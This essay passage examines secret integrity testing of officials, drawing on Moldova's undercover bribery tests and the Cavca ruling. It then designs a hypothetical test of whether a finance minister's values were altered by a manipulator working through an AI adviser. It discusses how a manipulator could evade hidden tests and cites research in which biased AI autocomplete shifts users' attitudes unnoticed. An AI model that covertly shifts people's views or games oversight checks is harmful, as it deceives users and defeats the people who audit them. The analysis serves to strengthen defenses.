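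Random selection would not prevent this. Brazil's lottery protects mayors because it decides who is audited and other rules limit what the auditors may examine. The Pentagon's draft programme would have chosen people at random, but that does little to protect a general if the examiner can ask whether he agrees with the defense secretary. Officials may also have no real choice about taking the test, an issue on which a Moldovan court has ruled.

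A value test would be even easier to misuse than a polygraph, because it is supposed to cover opinions. A polygraph examiner who asks about criticism of the director is clearly no longer looking for spies. But someone testing a finance minister's values could include a dilemma about whether to obey the prime minister, and record her growing independence as a suspicious change. To prevent this, a government could publish the subjects that the test may cover and rule out questions about support for the party or its leaders. A manipulator would then know that the test would not detect an effort to turn the minister against the prime minister, but the prime minister could not use it to find disloyal ministers.

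## Moldova: undercover integrity tests of officials

A person who takes a polygraph knows they are being tested and may be able to refuse. In April 2018, Moldova's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that made a lie detector test compulsory for candidates for president or deputy president of the National Integrity Authority, which checks officials' assets and conflicts of interest. Teodor Cârnaț, a former candidate, had challenged the rule, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan top court declares unconstitutional lie detector test for aspirants for office* (2018).

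Moldova also gives officials integrity tests that they cannot refuse to take. A tester posing as an ordinary citizen offers an official a bribe and secretly records the response. The law allowing this is public, so officials know the tests happen, but they cannot tell a test from a real offer.

### What Law no. 325 allowed

Moldova's parliament passed Law no. 325, on professional integrity testing, in December 2013. Bribery is hard to investigate because both sides gain from it and so have no reason to report it. *Integrity Testing* (Hoppe, 2014), a paper for the Council of Europe, cites a 2010 survey in which more than a quarter of Moldovans had come across bribery in public offices.

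The paper reprints the law in English. It defines a test as a simulated situation, similar to the official's normal work, in which the tester passively observes the official's reaction. A tester could apply for a permit and see whether the official asked for money. But testers could also offer goods, services and favours, use false identities and, if the test could not work otherwise, do things that would normally be offences. They had to record every test.

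The law covered the staff of nearly every public body, including ministries, local authorities, the central bank, prosecutors' offices and courts at all levels. It did not cover ministers or members of parliament, although in a 2014 appeal published by CRJM, a Moldovan legal research group, several NGOs asked for them to be included.

The National Anticorruption Centre (NAC) was responsible for testing almost all officials. The intelligence service tested the NAC's staff, and the intelligence service's own security division tested the service's staff. The testers did not need to suspect an official before testing them. They could choose officials because of corruption risks in a workplace, information they already held, or a request from the head of the institution. A senior officer approved a confidential plan for each test, which no judge had to see. The plan set out the scenario and the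 ways the official might respond.

Employers had to dismiss anyone who went along with corruption during a test, and officials could not avoid dismissal by resigning first. The NAC and the intelligence service kept a record of the results, but prosecutors could not use a test as evidence in a criminal trial. When an official passed, the employer told the staff that a test had taken place but not who had taken it.

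The law made public that testing existed, how it generally worked and what counted as failure, but kept the date, the scenario and the tester's identity secret. Employers also had to tell every official that they might be tested, and officials had to sign to confirm they had been told. This was fair to officials and helped the tests deter misconduct.

The tests may have had a large early effect. In Verfassungsblog's *It's Not a Trap* (2025), Hoppe recalls that the number of officials reporting bribe offers rose from almost zero to several dozen when testing began, and that judges reported offers for the first time. The NAC's deputy head called the mood a "healthy hysteria". Hoppe strongly supports the tests and gives no exact figures. The rise in reports suggests that officials had begun to treat offers as possible tests, but it does not prove that they took fewer bribes.

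### The dispute over testing judges

In June 2014, four Communist members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court whether the NAC could lawfully test judges. The court had a stake in the answer because it was on the list of bodies open to testing. That September, an NAC representative mentioned a proposal to take the court off the list, which CRJM (2014) opposed.

The Constitutional Court asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, for advice. CRJM's *Newsletter no. 4* (2014) summarises the brief the commission delivered that December. The commission supported the fight against corruption but found serious faults in the law. The NAC answered to the executive, yet the law let it assess judges' general performance as well as whether they took bribes, without clear criteria. A government could use this power to discipline courts whose rulings it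 disliked.

The commission also objected that secret recording without adequate control intruded on judges' private lives and could be used to influence them. It thought the law broke the European rules on undercover agents, which require formal authorisation and good reason to suspect the person beforehand, and forbid the agent to incite a crime. In its view, a tester who approached a judge for the first time with a bribe was an agent provocateur. Parliament's oversight was weak because it relied mainly on annual statistics from the agencies that ran the tests. The commission wanted an independent court to review the tests, at least afterwards.

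Hoppe's paper, which the NAC had requested, appeared four days later. In it, Hoppe argued that integrity tests protect judicial independence because a corrupt judge is willing to sell it, and that a fake bribe cannot change the outcome of a trial. This answers only part of the objection, because an agency that holds a secret recording of a judge could still use it to influence later verdicts, including those in the agency's own cases.

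Transparency International Moldova, the local branch of the anti-corruption organisation, also defended the law. According to IPN's *NGO concerned that testing of integrity of judges can be declared unconstitutional*, it argued that the Venice Commission had only asked for better provisions on judges, and that striking down the law would make it harder to fight corruption throughout the public sector. It also accused the Constitutional Court of adding to the published brief a sentence that called the whole law disputable. This was probably mistaken, because Hoppe, who also supports testing, later quoted much the same sentence as paragraph 93 of the brief.

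The Constitutional Court ruled on the tests in April 2015. IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges* reports that the court's president, Alexandru Tănase, said the state could test all public officials without exception, and that the problem was the testing method and the institution in charge. CRJM's *Newsletter no. 6* (2015) lists the faults in more detail. The NAC could test people without prior grounds, and its testers had unlimited discretion. Officials could defend themselves only after their punishment, without full access to the evidence. Dismissal was compulsory even where it was disproportionate. Testers could provoke offences and record people secretly without a judge's permission. The NAC was not independent enough to test judges, because the prime minister proposed its director's appointment and dismissal. The court also saw a risk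 that the intelligence service would use its new powers for other purposes.

The ruling left the principle of testing intact, but Cristina Țarnă of the NAC said that it blocked testing almost completely because testers could no longer film anyone. According to Hoppe, the number of bribe offers that officials reported fell back to almost zero.

Hoppe also accuses the court of serving a ruling elite that profited from corruption, and of misrepresenting the law as covering judges. The second accusation is wrong, because the list of tested bodies in Hoppe's 2014 paper includes the courts. The judges' motives are harder to assess, but their main objections followed the Venice Commission's, and the lack of a proper defence caused trouble again ten years later.

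### Two attempts to repair the law

The Ministry of Justice first proposed to remove individual penalties. Its note on the draft, the Government of Moldova's *Nota informativă la proiectul Legii privind modificarea și completarea Legii nr. 325*, explains that without penalties the strict standards of a fair trial would no longer apply. The NAC would choose institutions at random by published criteria and presume that their staff were honest. Testers would have to stay passive, and a judge would check their work before and after each test. Officials who failed could restore their reputations by taking another test.

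The bill that reached parliament in 2016 renamed the procedure "institutional integrity assessment" and brought back dismissal. An official who failed could lose the job and be unable to get another public post for five years. In CRJM's *Opinie cu privire la proiectul de lege nr. 434* (2016), five NGOs called the mechanism dangerous and urged parliament to reject it. One of them, Transparency International Moldova, had defended the original law.

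The NGOs objected mainly that a judge would authorise testing in an institution without knowing who would be tested or why. The NAC would choose whom to test from about 65,000 officials and approve the scenarios itself, which the NGOs described as mass control. It could also reassess an institution as often as it liked and propose dismissing the institution's head. This would give it power over the prosecutors who supervised its investigations and the judges who tried its cases. The NGOs noted that neither the NAC nor the intelligence service had revealed how many of its own employees had failed a test.

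Parliament nevertheless adopted an amended law. A judge must now authorise testing in an institution, and the same judge decides afterwards which officials have failed. The authorisation stays confidential until the NAC sends its report to the institution, according to a passage of the law quoted by the Supreme Court of Justice of Moldova.

### The inspector and the chainsaw

Ivan Cavca ran a local office of Moldova's Environmental Protection Inspectorate and had a clean disciplinary record. In early 2019 the NAC used audits, NGO reports, statistics and confirmed cases to identify corruption risks in the inspectorate. A judge approved a plan to test its staff at random. The European Court of Human Rights describes what followed in its judgment in *Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025).

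On 22 May somebody phoned Cavca's office to report illegal tree-felling. At the site Cavca found a man, S., who had cut down a tree with a chainsaw. S. was an undercover tester. He suggested settling the matter unofficially and offered bribes, which according to Cavca included brandy, fish and money. Cavca refused and fined him.

S. later came to the office to prove that he had paid the fine, and Cavca told him the inspectorate also had to confiscate the chainsaw. According to the government, Cavca signalled to him not to speak, took him outside and said he had had no choice, because there had been a complaint and a forester had been watching. He promised to help in future if S. warned him first. S. asked whether Cavca needed the chainsaw. Cavca said he did and showed S. a car where he could leave it.

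In January 2020 the judge who had authorised the test decided that Cavca had failed it. The judge wrote that Cavca would have misbehaved even without the tester's involvement, but gave no reasons. Cavca was not at the hearing, because nobody had summoned him, and only the inspectorate had a right to appeal. The inspectorate dismissed him in May. He challenged the dismissal in three courts, arguing that S. had incited him, and none of them addressed the argument. The law required them to accept that he had failed. The Constitutional Court struck down this part of the law in December 2021, but this did not help Cavca, because the ruling did not apply retroactively except in the case before the court.

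European case law on criminal trials defines entrapment as pressure from state agents that makes someone commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. To avoid it, agents must remain essentially passive while investigating. Courts check whether there were objective reasons to suspect the person beforehand, and the prosecution must disprove any plausible claim of entrapment by the defendant.

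The European Court of Human Rights held that an integrity test is not entrapment in itself. The test recreates situations from an official's normal work to see whether the official follows professional rules, and failing it does not lead to criminal charges. Corruption is also hard to uncover by other means, and knowing that any bribe offer could be a test discourages officials from accepting real ones. The court therefore did not require prior suspicion of an individual, but authorities who test a group at random must show that the group as a whole has a corruption risk. The court departed from the Venice Commission and the Constitutional Court, which had applied the stricter standards of criminal cases.

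The court nevertheless borrowed some protections from criminal law, because a test can decide whether somebody keeps a job.

| Stage | What a fair test requires | What happened in Cavca's case |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Evidence of risk in the group, and a judge's review of the need for testing and the way it will work | The NAC had the evidence, and a judge approved the plan |
| Execution | No undue pressure from the tester | The court did not decide whether S. went too far |
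| Evaluation | A hearing with the official and the tester, a reasoned answer to any claim of entrapment, and a right to appeal | Cavca had none of these |

The judges unanimously found that Moldova had violated Cavca's right to a fair hearing. They awarded him €1,375 for costs but nothing for lost salary, because they could not know whether he would have won after a proper hearing. He can use the judgment to ask for a new hearing in Moldova.

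The court did not settle how far a tester may go. Hoppe reads the judgment as allowing testers a more active role than police have in a criminal sting, and thinks S. could fairly repeat the offer because Cavca had not firmly rebuked him. On this view, testers still could not use emotional blackmail or offer bribes of about twice the usual amount.

Cavca also complained that the inspectorate had never told him he could face a test. In 2016 Moldova's Supreme Court had reinstated an official for this reason, but the Moldovan courts did not answer Cavca's complaint, and the European court did not rule on it. So it is still unclear whether a covert test would be fair to someone who did not know such tests existed.

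### Three arguments about secrecy

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if making its principle public would defeat its purpose. For example, a large state that announced a plan to annex its smaller neighbours would drive them to unite against it. Moldova's principle was that any official might meet an undercover tester. Making this public does not defeat the policy's purpose and is even necessary to it, since officials have to know about the tests to fear them. Kant thought that a principle that needs publicity to succeed is consistent with justice.

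But the result of Kant's test depends on which principle the government is actually following. If the NAC had tested judges because they had ruled against the government, it could not have admitted this without discrediting the tests. The 2013 law kept the reasons for each test in a confidential plan, so outsiders could not have found out. Kant also warned that an unjust plan can pass his test, because a sufficiently powerful ruler has no need to hide it. A government with a secure majority could openly announce loyalty tests for officials.

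In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a democracy may keep the details of a policy secret if citizens and their representatives have had the chance to debate whether it should. He requires an actual public decision to permit the secrecy, whereas Kant asks only whether the policy could be public. Moldova's tests formally meet Thompson's requirement because parliament passed a published law specifying what testers could hide.

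The actual debate was less satisfactory. According to IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing*, Moldova had committed to having the relevant Council of Europe bodies, in this case the Venice Commission, assess such bills before adoption, but the drafters of the 2013 law ignored this commitment. The NGOs complained in 2016 that the authorities had held no public debates on the amendments after the bill reached parliament. A public decision also has to be open to revision, which requires information about how the secret power has worked. Annual totals show how many officials failed, but not whether testers put too much pressure on officials or singled out the government's critics.

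The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen offered a partial defence of secrecy in a 1984 article on criminal law. He distinguished conduct rules, which tell people how to behave, from decision rules, which tell judges and other officials how to treat those who break them. He imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms. The public would hear that threats are no excuse for committing a crime, and so would resist threats as firmly as they could. Judges would hear that they should excuse a person who gave in to a terrible threat. Real legal systems cannot separate the two audiences completely, but most people know little about how courts decide.

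Moldova's conduct rule required officials to refuse bribes and report them. One decision rule concerned how often a tester could repeat an offer. If every official knew that testers could offer only once, a corrupt one could refuse the first offer and safely accept the second, which is a reason to keep such a rule secret. Secrecy does not stop honest officials from obeying the law, because they can know to refuse a bribe, such as the chainsaw offered to Cavca, without knowing the limits on testers.

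However, the hidden rule in Dan-Cohen's example is lenient, so it does the accused no harm. A hidden rule that gets someone dismissed is much harder to defend, because that person has to be able to argue that the tester or the judge applied it wrongly. Once courts publish their reasons for ruling on such arguments, other officials can read them. The separation was especially weak under the 2013 law, since the judges who would rule on dismissals could face tests themselves.

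### Why views are harder to test than bribe-taking

Undercover bribery tests are tolerable largely because officials have a clear rule to follow. They can pass by refusing every bribe, even if they don't know when a test will happen or what it will involve. The finance minister has no such rule. Nobody could reasonably order her to keep her views on public debt unchanged, and she could not reliably obey an order to avoid manipulation, because she might never notice it.

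The European Court of Human Rights treated Cavca's case as disciplinary partly because Moldova had punished the attitude he showed during a test rather than a specific prohibited act. That attitude was a willingness to break a published duty, which he showed by taking a chainsaw. The Court's description makes his offence sound closer to a matter of values, but a minister who prefers borrowing to pension cuts breaks no duty, and many honest ministers have that preference.

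European human rights law also protects political views much more strongly than it protects a wish to take bribes. In 1995 the same court ruled in favour of Dorothea Vogt, a German schoolteacher whose state had dismissed her for her activities in the Communist Party. It accepted that Germany could expect its civil servants to be loyal to the constitution, but found dismissal disproportionate, partly because nobody had shown she had misused her position in the classroom. A tester who found that a minister's values had changed would likewise not have shown that she had done anything wrong. If somebody had manipulated her, dismissing her would punish the victim.

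A test of views also endangers opponents of the government more than a bribery test does. An honest official whom the prime minister dislikes can pass a fair bribery test by refusing the bribe, but an official who disagrees with the prime minister about pensions can pass a test of views only by agreeing or pretending to. The Moldovan judges already feared that the intelligence service would misuse a test for bribery. A test of views could be misused even without cheating, because if the government decided which changes of view were suspicious, an accurate test would identify its critics.

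Entrapment also takes a different form in a test of whether the minister is open to manipulation. An undercover tester might argue for more borrowing and see whether she was persuaded. If she was, the tester could have caused the change the test was meant to detect. Cavca could at least give back the value of the chainsaw after the test, but the minister might keep her new opinion.

In a bribery case, the judge has to decide whether the official would have taken a bribe without the tester's encouragement, and can look for evidence in a recording of the offer. The Moldovan judge answered this question without giving reasons. A judge who reviewed the test of the minister's values would have to decide whether she would have changed her mind without the manipulator, which is harder because the months of reading, meetings and conversations beforehand may have left no complete record.

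## Applying the cases to a test of an official's values

Suppose the finance minister's government decides to test her values despite these difficulties, and agrees beforehand that a bad result will lead only to a closer look at her and her adviser. The test below is an illustration, and nobody has built one like it. On the day she takes office, the tester divides her values into 50 domains, such as public debt, pensions and press freedom, and records her answers to several dilemmas in each as a baseline. Later, on a date she does not know in advance, a computer picks ten domains at random, and she answers a mix of old and new dilemmas in those ten.

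### What a draw of ten domains can catch

If a manipulator has altered one domain, the draw has a 10 in 50 chance of including it, or 20 per cent. If the manipulator has altered five, it is easiest to start with the chance that the draw misses them all. The computer leaves out 40 domains. The chance that the first altered domain is one of them is 40/50, the chance that the second is too is then 39/49, and so on:

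40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 ≈ 0.31

The draw therefore includes at least one of the five about 69 per cent of the time. The chance of catching the manipulation is lower, because the dilemmas in a domain may not reveal a change. The last column of this table assumes that each change has a 50 per cent chance of being missed, independently of the others.

| Altered domains | Draw includes at least one | Test reveals at least one |
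|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 69% | 42% |
| 10 | 92% | 67% |

As with the earlier draw of 40 dilemmas, the test is much better at exposing broad changes than narrow ones. Repeating it improves the chance of catching a narrow change. If only one domain has been altered, two fresh draws a year for four years have an 83 per cent chance of including it at least once. If each draw that includes the domain still has a 50 per cent chance of missing the change, the chance of catching it over the four years is 57 per cent. But if the dilemmas are the wrong kind to reveal the change, repeating the test will not help. The minister may also have signed the bank's borrowing plan before a later test catches the change.

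The tester could instead include borrowing every time and draw the other nine domains at random. The chance of testing borrowing would rise from 20 to 100 per cent, while the chance of testing each of the other domains would fall only to 9 in 49, or about 18 per cent. Like the announced speed checks in Belgium, this works best if the people it is meant to catch cannot easily go elsewhere. A bank that wants to lend money would gain little from changing the minister's views on press freedom, though it could take special care over how she answers questions about debt.

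False alarms are a bigger problem than the size of the draw. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put the same survey questions to 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart, and the adults gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. If the minister were as consistent as they were and the tester asked one question in each of ten domains, she could expect to change about two answers in a fortnight without anybody influencing her. Asking several questions per domain would average out some of this variation. But even if the tester cut the rate of false alarms to 5 per cent per domain, 40 per cent of honest ministers would trigger at least one alarm in ten domains. As with the polygraph, the chance that an alarm is correct then depends heavily on how common manipulation is.

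### Opponents who prepare and opponents who predict

Secrecy is most useful against a manipulator who prepares for known items. If the bank knew which ten domains the test would cover, it could safely alter any of the other 40. The odds in the table apply only until the dilemmas leak.

A manipulator who can predict how the minister's former self would answer any question does not need a list. It can coach a minister who is faking, or use a model of a sincere minister to check whether she would still answer as she used to. Current AI systems can make such predictions to some extent. Park and colleagues gave an AI model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant, along with the participant's answers to other survey questions. The model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the answers it had not seen, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. When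 people answered the same questions again, they matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the model closed two-thirds of the gap between guessing and that level.

However, a model can score well on such measures mainly by knowing what most people think. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and studied how far each person's answer was above or below it. About 2,000 people had answered some questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, which let the researchers separate stable differences from noise. Stable differences made up 61 per cent of the variation. Most were specific to particular questions, as when somebody likes jazz and dislikes coriander, rather than the result of a general habit of giving high or low answers. An AI model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's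 own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. Most of this part remained unrecovered even with richer descriptions of the person, other models or extra training on human answers.

These models were older than the one Park and colleagues used and had no interviews to work from, so a well-equipped manipulator today could probably do better. The minister is also an easy subject, because her job is policy and a model could learn from years of her speeches. On questions about support for policies, the model Ahn and colleagues examined recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part, compared with less than a hundredth on other questions.

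Because earlier answers are so valuable, the baseline is the most useful thing a manipulator could steal, and it needs at least as much protection as the dilemmas. For the same reason, the tester cannot rely on an AI model to work out how the minister would once have answered dilemmas she never saw.

Choices with real stakes may reveal more about this kind of manipulation. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues also played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict these choices, since its average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between the first and second time they played. A manipulated minister also can't fake a real choice without giving something up, because if she turns down the bank's bid to look like her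 old self, she has done what her old self would have done. But small games between strangers differ greatly from government borrowing, so it is only a reasonable guess that a minister's real decisions would also be hard to predict.

### A minister with nothing to hide

If a minister does not know that anyone has manipulated her, keeping the test secret does not affect how honestly she answers. She would give the same answers if the tester gave her the dilemmas a week early, as long as nobody used the week to manipulate her further. The tester also can't rely on asking her whether her values have changed, because people are poor at noticing such changes in themselves.

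In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. They then used a hidden strip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, and asked the participants to read out their ratings and explain them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals, but 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even on statements they had rated 1 or 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than the rest.

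How often people notice depends on the method. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants corrected only 12 per cent of the changes to their political answers when the researchers used a similar trick, but 41 per cent in a second experiment with a procedure less like a magic trick. Both studies altered the record of people's answers, not their values. An experiment on AI writing assistance is closer to the minister's situation. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues showed biased suggestions to people writing about subjects such as the death penalty. The writers' attitudes moved towards the AI system's position, and most did not realise that the system was biased.

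The trick with the paper strip also shows that if somebody altered the minister's baseline, she might accept the forged answers as her own and even explain why she had given them. The tester therefore needs a way to prove that the baseline is genuine.

### What a dismissal teaches

Suppose three ministers who have become more favourable to borrowing lose their posts in one year, while two who have changed their minds about defence keep theirs. The dismissals would reveal what the test is designed to detect, as Manheim warned about hidden measures in general.

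Strategic classification is the study of how people adapt to a rule that sorts them, such as a credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between a hidden rule and a published one when people try to game both. It identifies conditions under which the hidden rule makes more errors, in which case the decision-maker should publish the rule.

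Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes several times as many mistakes as with a published rule. The increase depends on how long people remember past rules and how many different kinds of people can make themselves look alike. If each older rule counts for nine-tenths as much as the one that followed it, mistakes can rise roughly tenfold. People who have to guess the rule may disguise themselves even when a published rule would have shown them that nothing they did would get them through. This makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn from them.

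Only part of this applies to the minister. Shao and colleagues assume that people see past rules in full, while a dismissal only hints at the rule behind it. They also assume that the decision-maker learns the truth after every decision, which a value tester may never do. Their results cover only rules that do not use chance, so the results do not show that a random draw would backfire.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) does consider chance, and concludes that hiding random choices helps against an opponent who only wants the decision-maker to fail, while revealing them helps with people whose interests partly match the decision-maker's. A value tester faces both, since a foreign government is a pure opponent but most ministers would like to show that nobody has corrupted them. But anything the tester tells a minister may soon reach her adviser.

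A government could make its reactions less informative by also opening quiet inquiries into a few randomly chosen ministers who had passed. An outsider who noticed an inquiry could not tell whether the minister had failed. However, these extra inquiries would intrude on people whom nobody suspects.

### Who keeps the secret

The people who keep a test secret become targets themselves. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, observe that the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, an earlier version of the article, they add that most known insiders turned only after joining, so an organisation has to keep watching people it has already vetted. Employees also collect access over the years because nobody cancels their old permissions. Personnel security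 has no reliable way to predict who will turn, and Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the causes of insider risk flimsy.

A manipulator could also change the values of a test's keepers instead of recruiting them. If the keepers used the minister's AI adviser to help write dilemmas, its operator would see the questions and could influence the people judging the answers. A keeper whose views on debt had shifted in the same direction as the minister's would see nothing strange in her answers. Keepers should therefore avoid the adviser and take value tests themselves, marked by somebody else. A published proposal for AI companies similarly recommends regularly rescreening the few employees allowed to talk to newly trained models.

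No single institution should hold all the secret dilemmas. Parliament, the courts and the national audit office could each write a third of them, so that one corrupted office could leak only its own share. The draw also needs protection. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) mentions an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that made the draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The paper also warns that an official can secretly repeat a computerised draw until the result is convenient. Suppose a prime minister knows five domains in which a critic has changed her mind. An honest draw of ten domains would include all five only about once in 8,400 attempts, but a computer could make that many attempts almost instantly.

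Kroll and colleagues describe one remedy, in which several parties who distrust each other produce the random number together. Suppose the domains are numbered from 0 to 49, and each of the three offices picks one of those numbers. If they pick 31, 44 and 8, the total is 83. Dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 33, so the minister's test includes domain 33. They repeat this until they have ten different domains. All three offices have to fix their choices before any of them reveals one, so that none can wait to see the other numbers. The outcome is then random as long as one office picks at random, even if the other two are working together.

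### Sealing the test in advance

They can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a sealed envelope. A standard program converts any file into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The tester can seal the whole test this way.

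1. Before the test, the tester puts the dilemmas and the marking key in one file and the minister's baseline in another, adds a long random number to each, and publishes the two fingerprints in the official gazette.
2. The minister takes the test.
3. If she challenges the result, the tester gives both files and their random numbers to a court. The public gets the dilemmas and the marking key once they are no longer in use, but not the baseline.
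4. Anyone who has a file can run the program on it and check that the fingerprint matches.

The random number prevents guessing. There are only about 10 billion ways to draw ten domains from 50, so without the random number a computer could fingerprint every possible draw and find the one that matched.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since the tester published the fingerprint, so the tester cannot have made the marking stricter after seeing a critic's answers, or rewritten the critic's old ones. But a baseline that was false when the tester sealed it will still match, so the minister should check and sign her baseline on the first day. The fingerprint also cannot show that the dilemmas stayed secret, since a keeper could have sold a copy the day before. It cannot show that the test detects manipulation either, because, as Kroll and colleagues stress, a rule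 can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule.

A dishonest tester could also seal a file of gibberish, or refuse to open the real one. Outsiders would then know that the tester had misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about a missing file. Under that rule, the minister's result would be disregarded if the tester could not open the test behind it.

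Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about sealed files without opening them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for government records, in which the public can check that officials followed secret rules and did not backdate anything. With such a proof, the tester could show that the sealed marking key, applied to the minister's sealed answers, gives the score she received. She could then verify her score while the dilemmas were still in use, but only if a computer did the marking, because no such proof can cover an examiner's impression of how she answered.

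### A right to challenge the result

A minister who failed the test would need at least the hearing, the reasons and the right of appeal that Cavca did not get in Moldova. Nobody who keeps the test or uses the same adviser should hear her appeal. Kroll and colleagues point out that courts often manage without full information, for example when part of the evidence is classified. But the minister has to see the dilemmas that counted against her, so each appeal makes some of them unusable in later tests, and the tester has to plan for replacements.

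The hardest question in an appeal is why the official changed her mind. Martin and Mercer note that people can sincerely explain a decision and still be wrong about what caused it, as the participants in the park were. The appeal should therefore not be decided by how fluently she explains herself. Dated notes, the reports she read at the time and second opinions from people who did not use the adviser would be better evidence.

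If the panel still cannot decide, it could leave her in office, replace the adviser, and have her reconsider the borrowing plan with independent advice. An honest minister would lose some time, and a manipulator would lose perhaps a year's work. Nobody would have to prove whether her values had been manipulated.

### What to publish and what to hide

These choices about the six things a tester can hide suit the example test, in which a bad result leads to an inquiry rather than directly to dismissal.

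| What the tester could hide | Publish, hide or publish later | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| That testing exists | Publish, including who has to take the test | A manipulator can target an adviser or official whom the test does not cover |
| When it happens | Publish how often tests take place, but hide each date until the day | Hiding the date does nothing to expose a minister who sincerely believes her new views |
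| The method | Publish, with its known error rates | A manipulator can rehearse the whole procedure on a model of the minister |
| The items and their pool | Hide, publish a fingerprint beforehand, and publish the dilemmas after their last use | Outsiders may find a biased dilemma only after it has harmed somebody |
| The scoring | Publish the general rule and the threshold for an inquiry now, and the marking key for each dilemma later | A manipulator can keep every change just below the threshold |
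| The result | Tell the minister and those who review her case, hide it from everyone else, and publish yearly totals later | The minister may tell her adviser, whose operator then learns what escapes the test |
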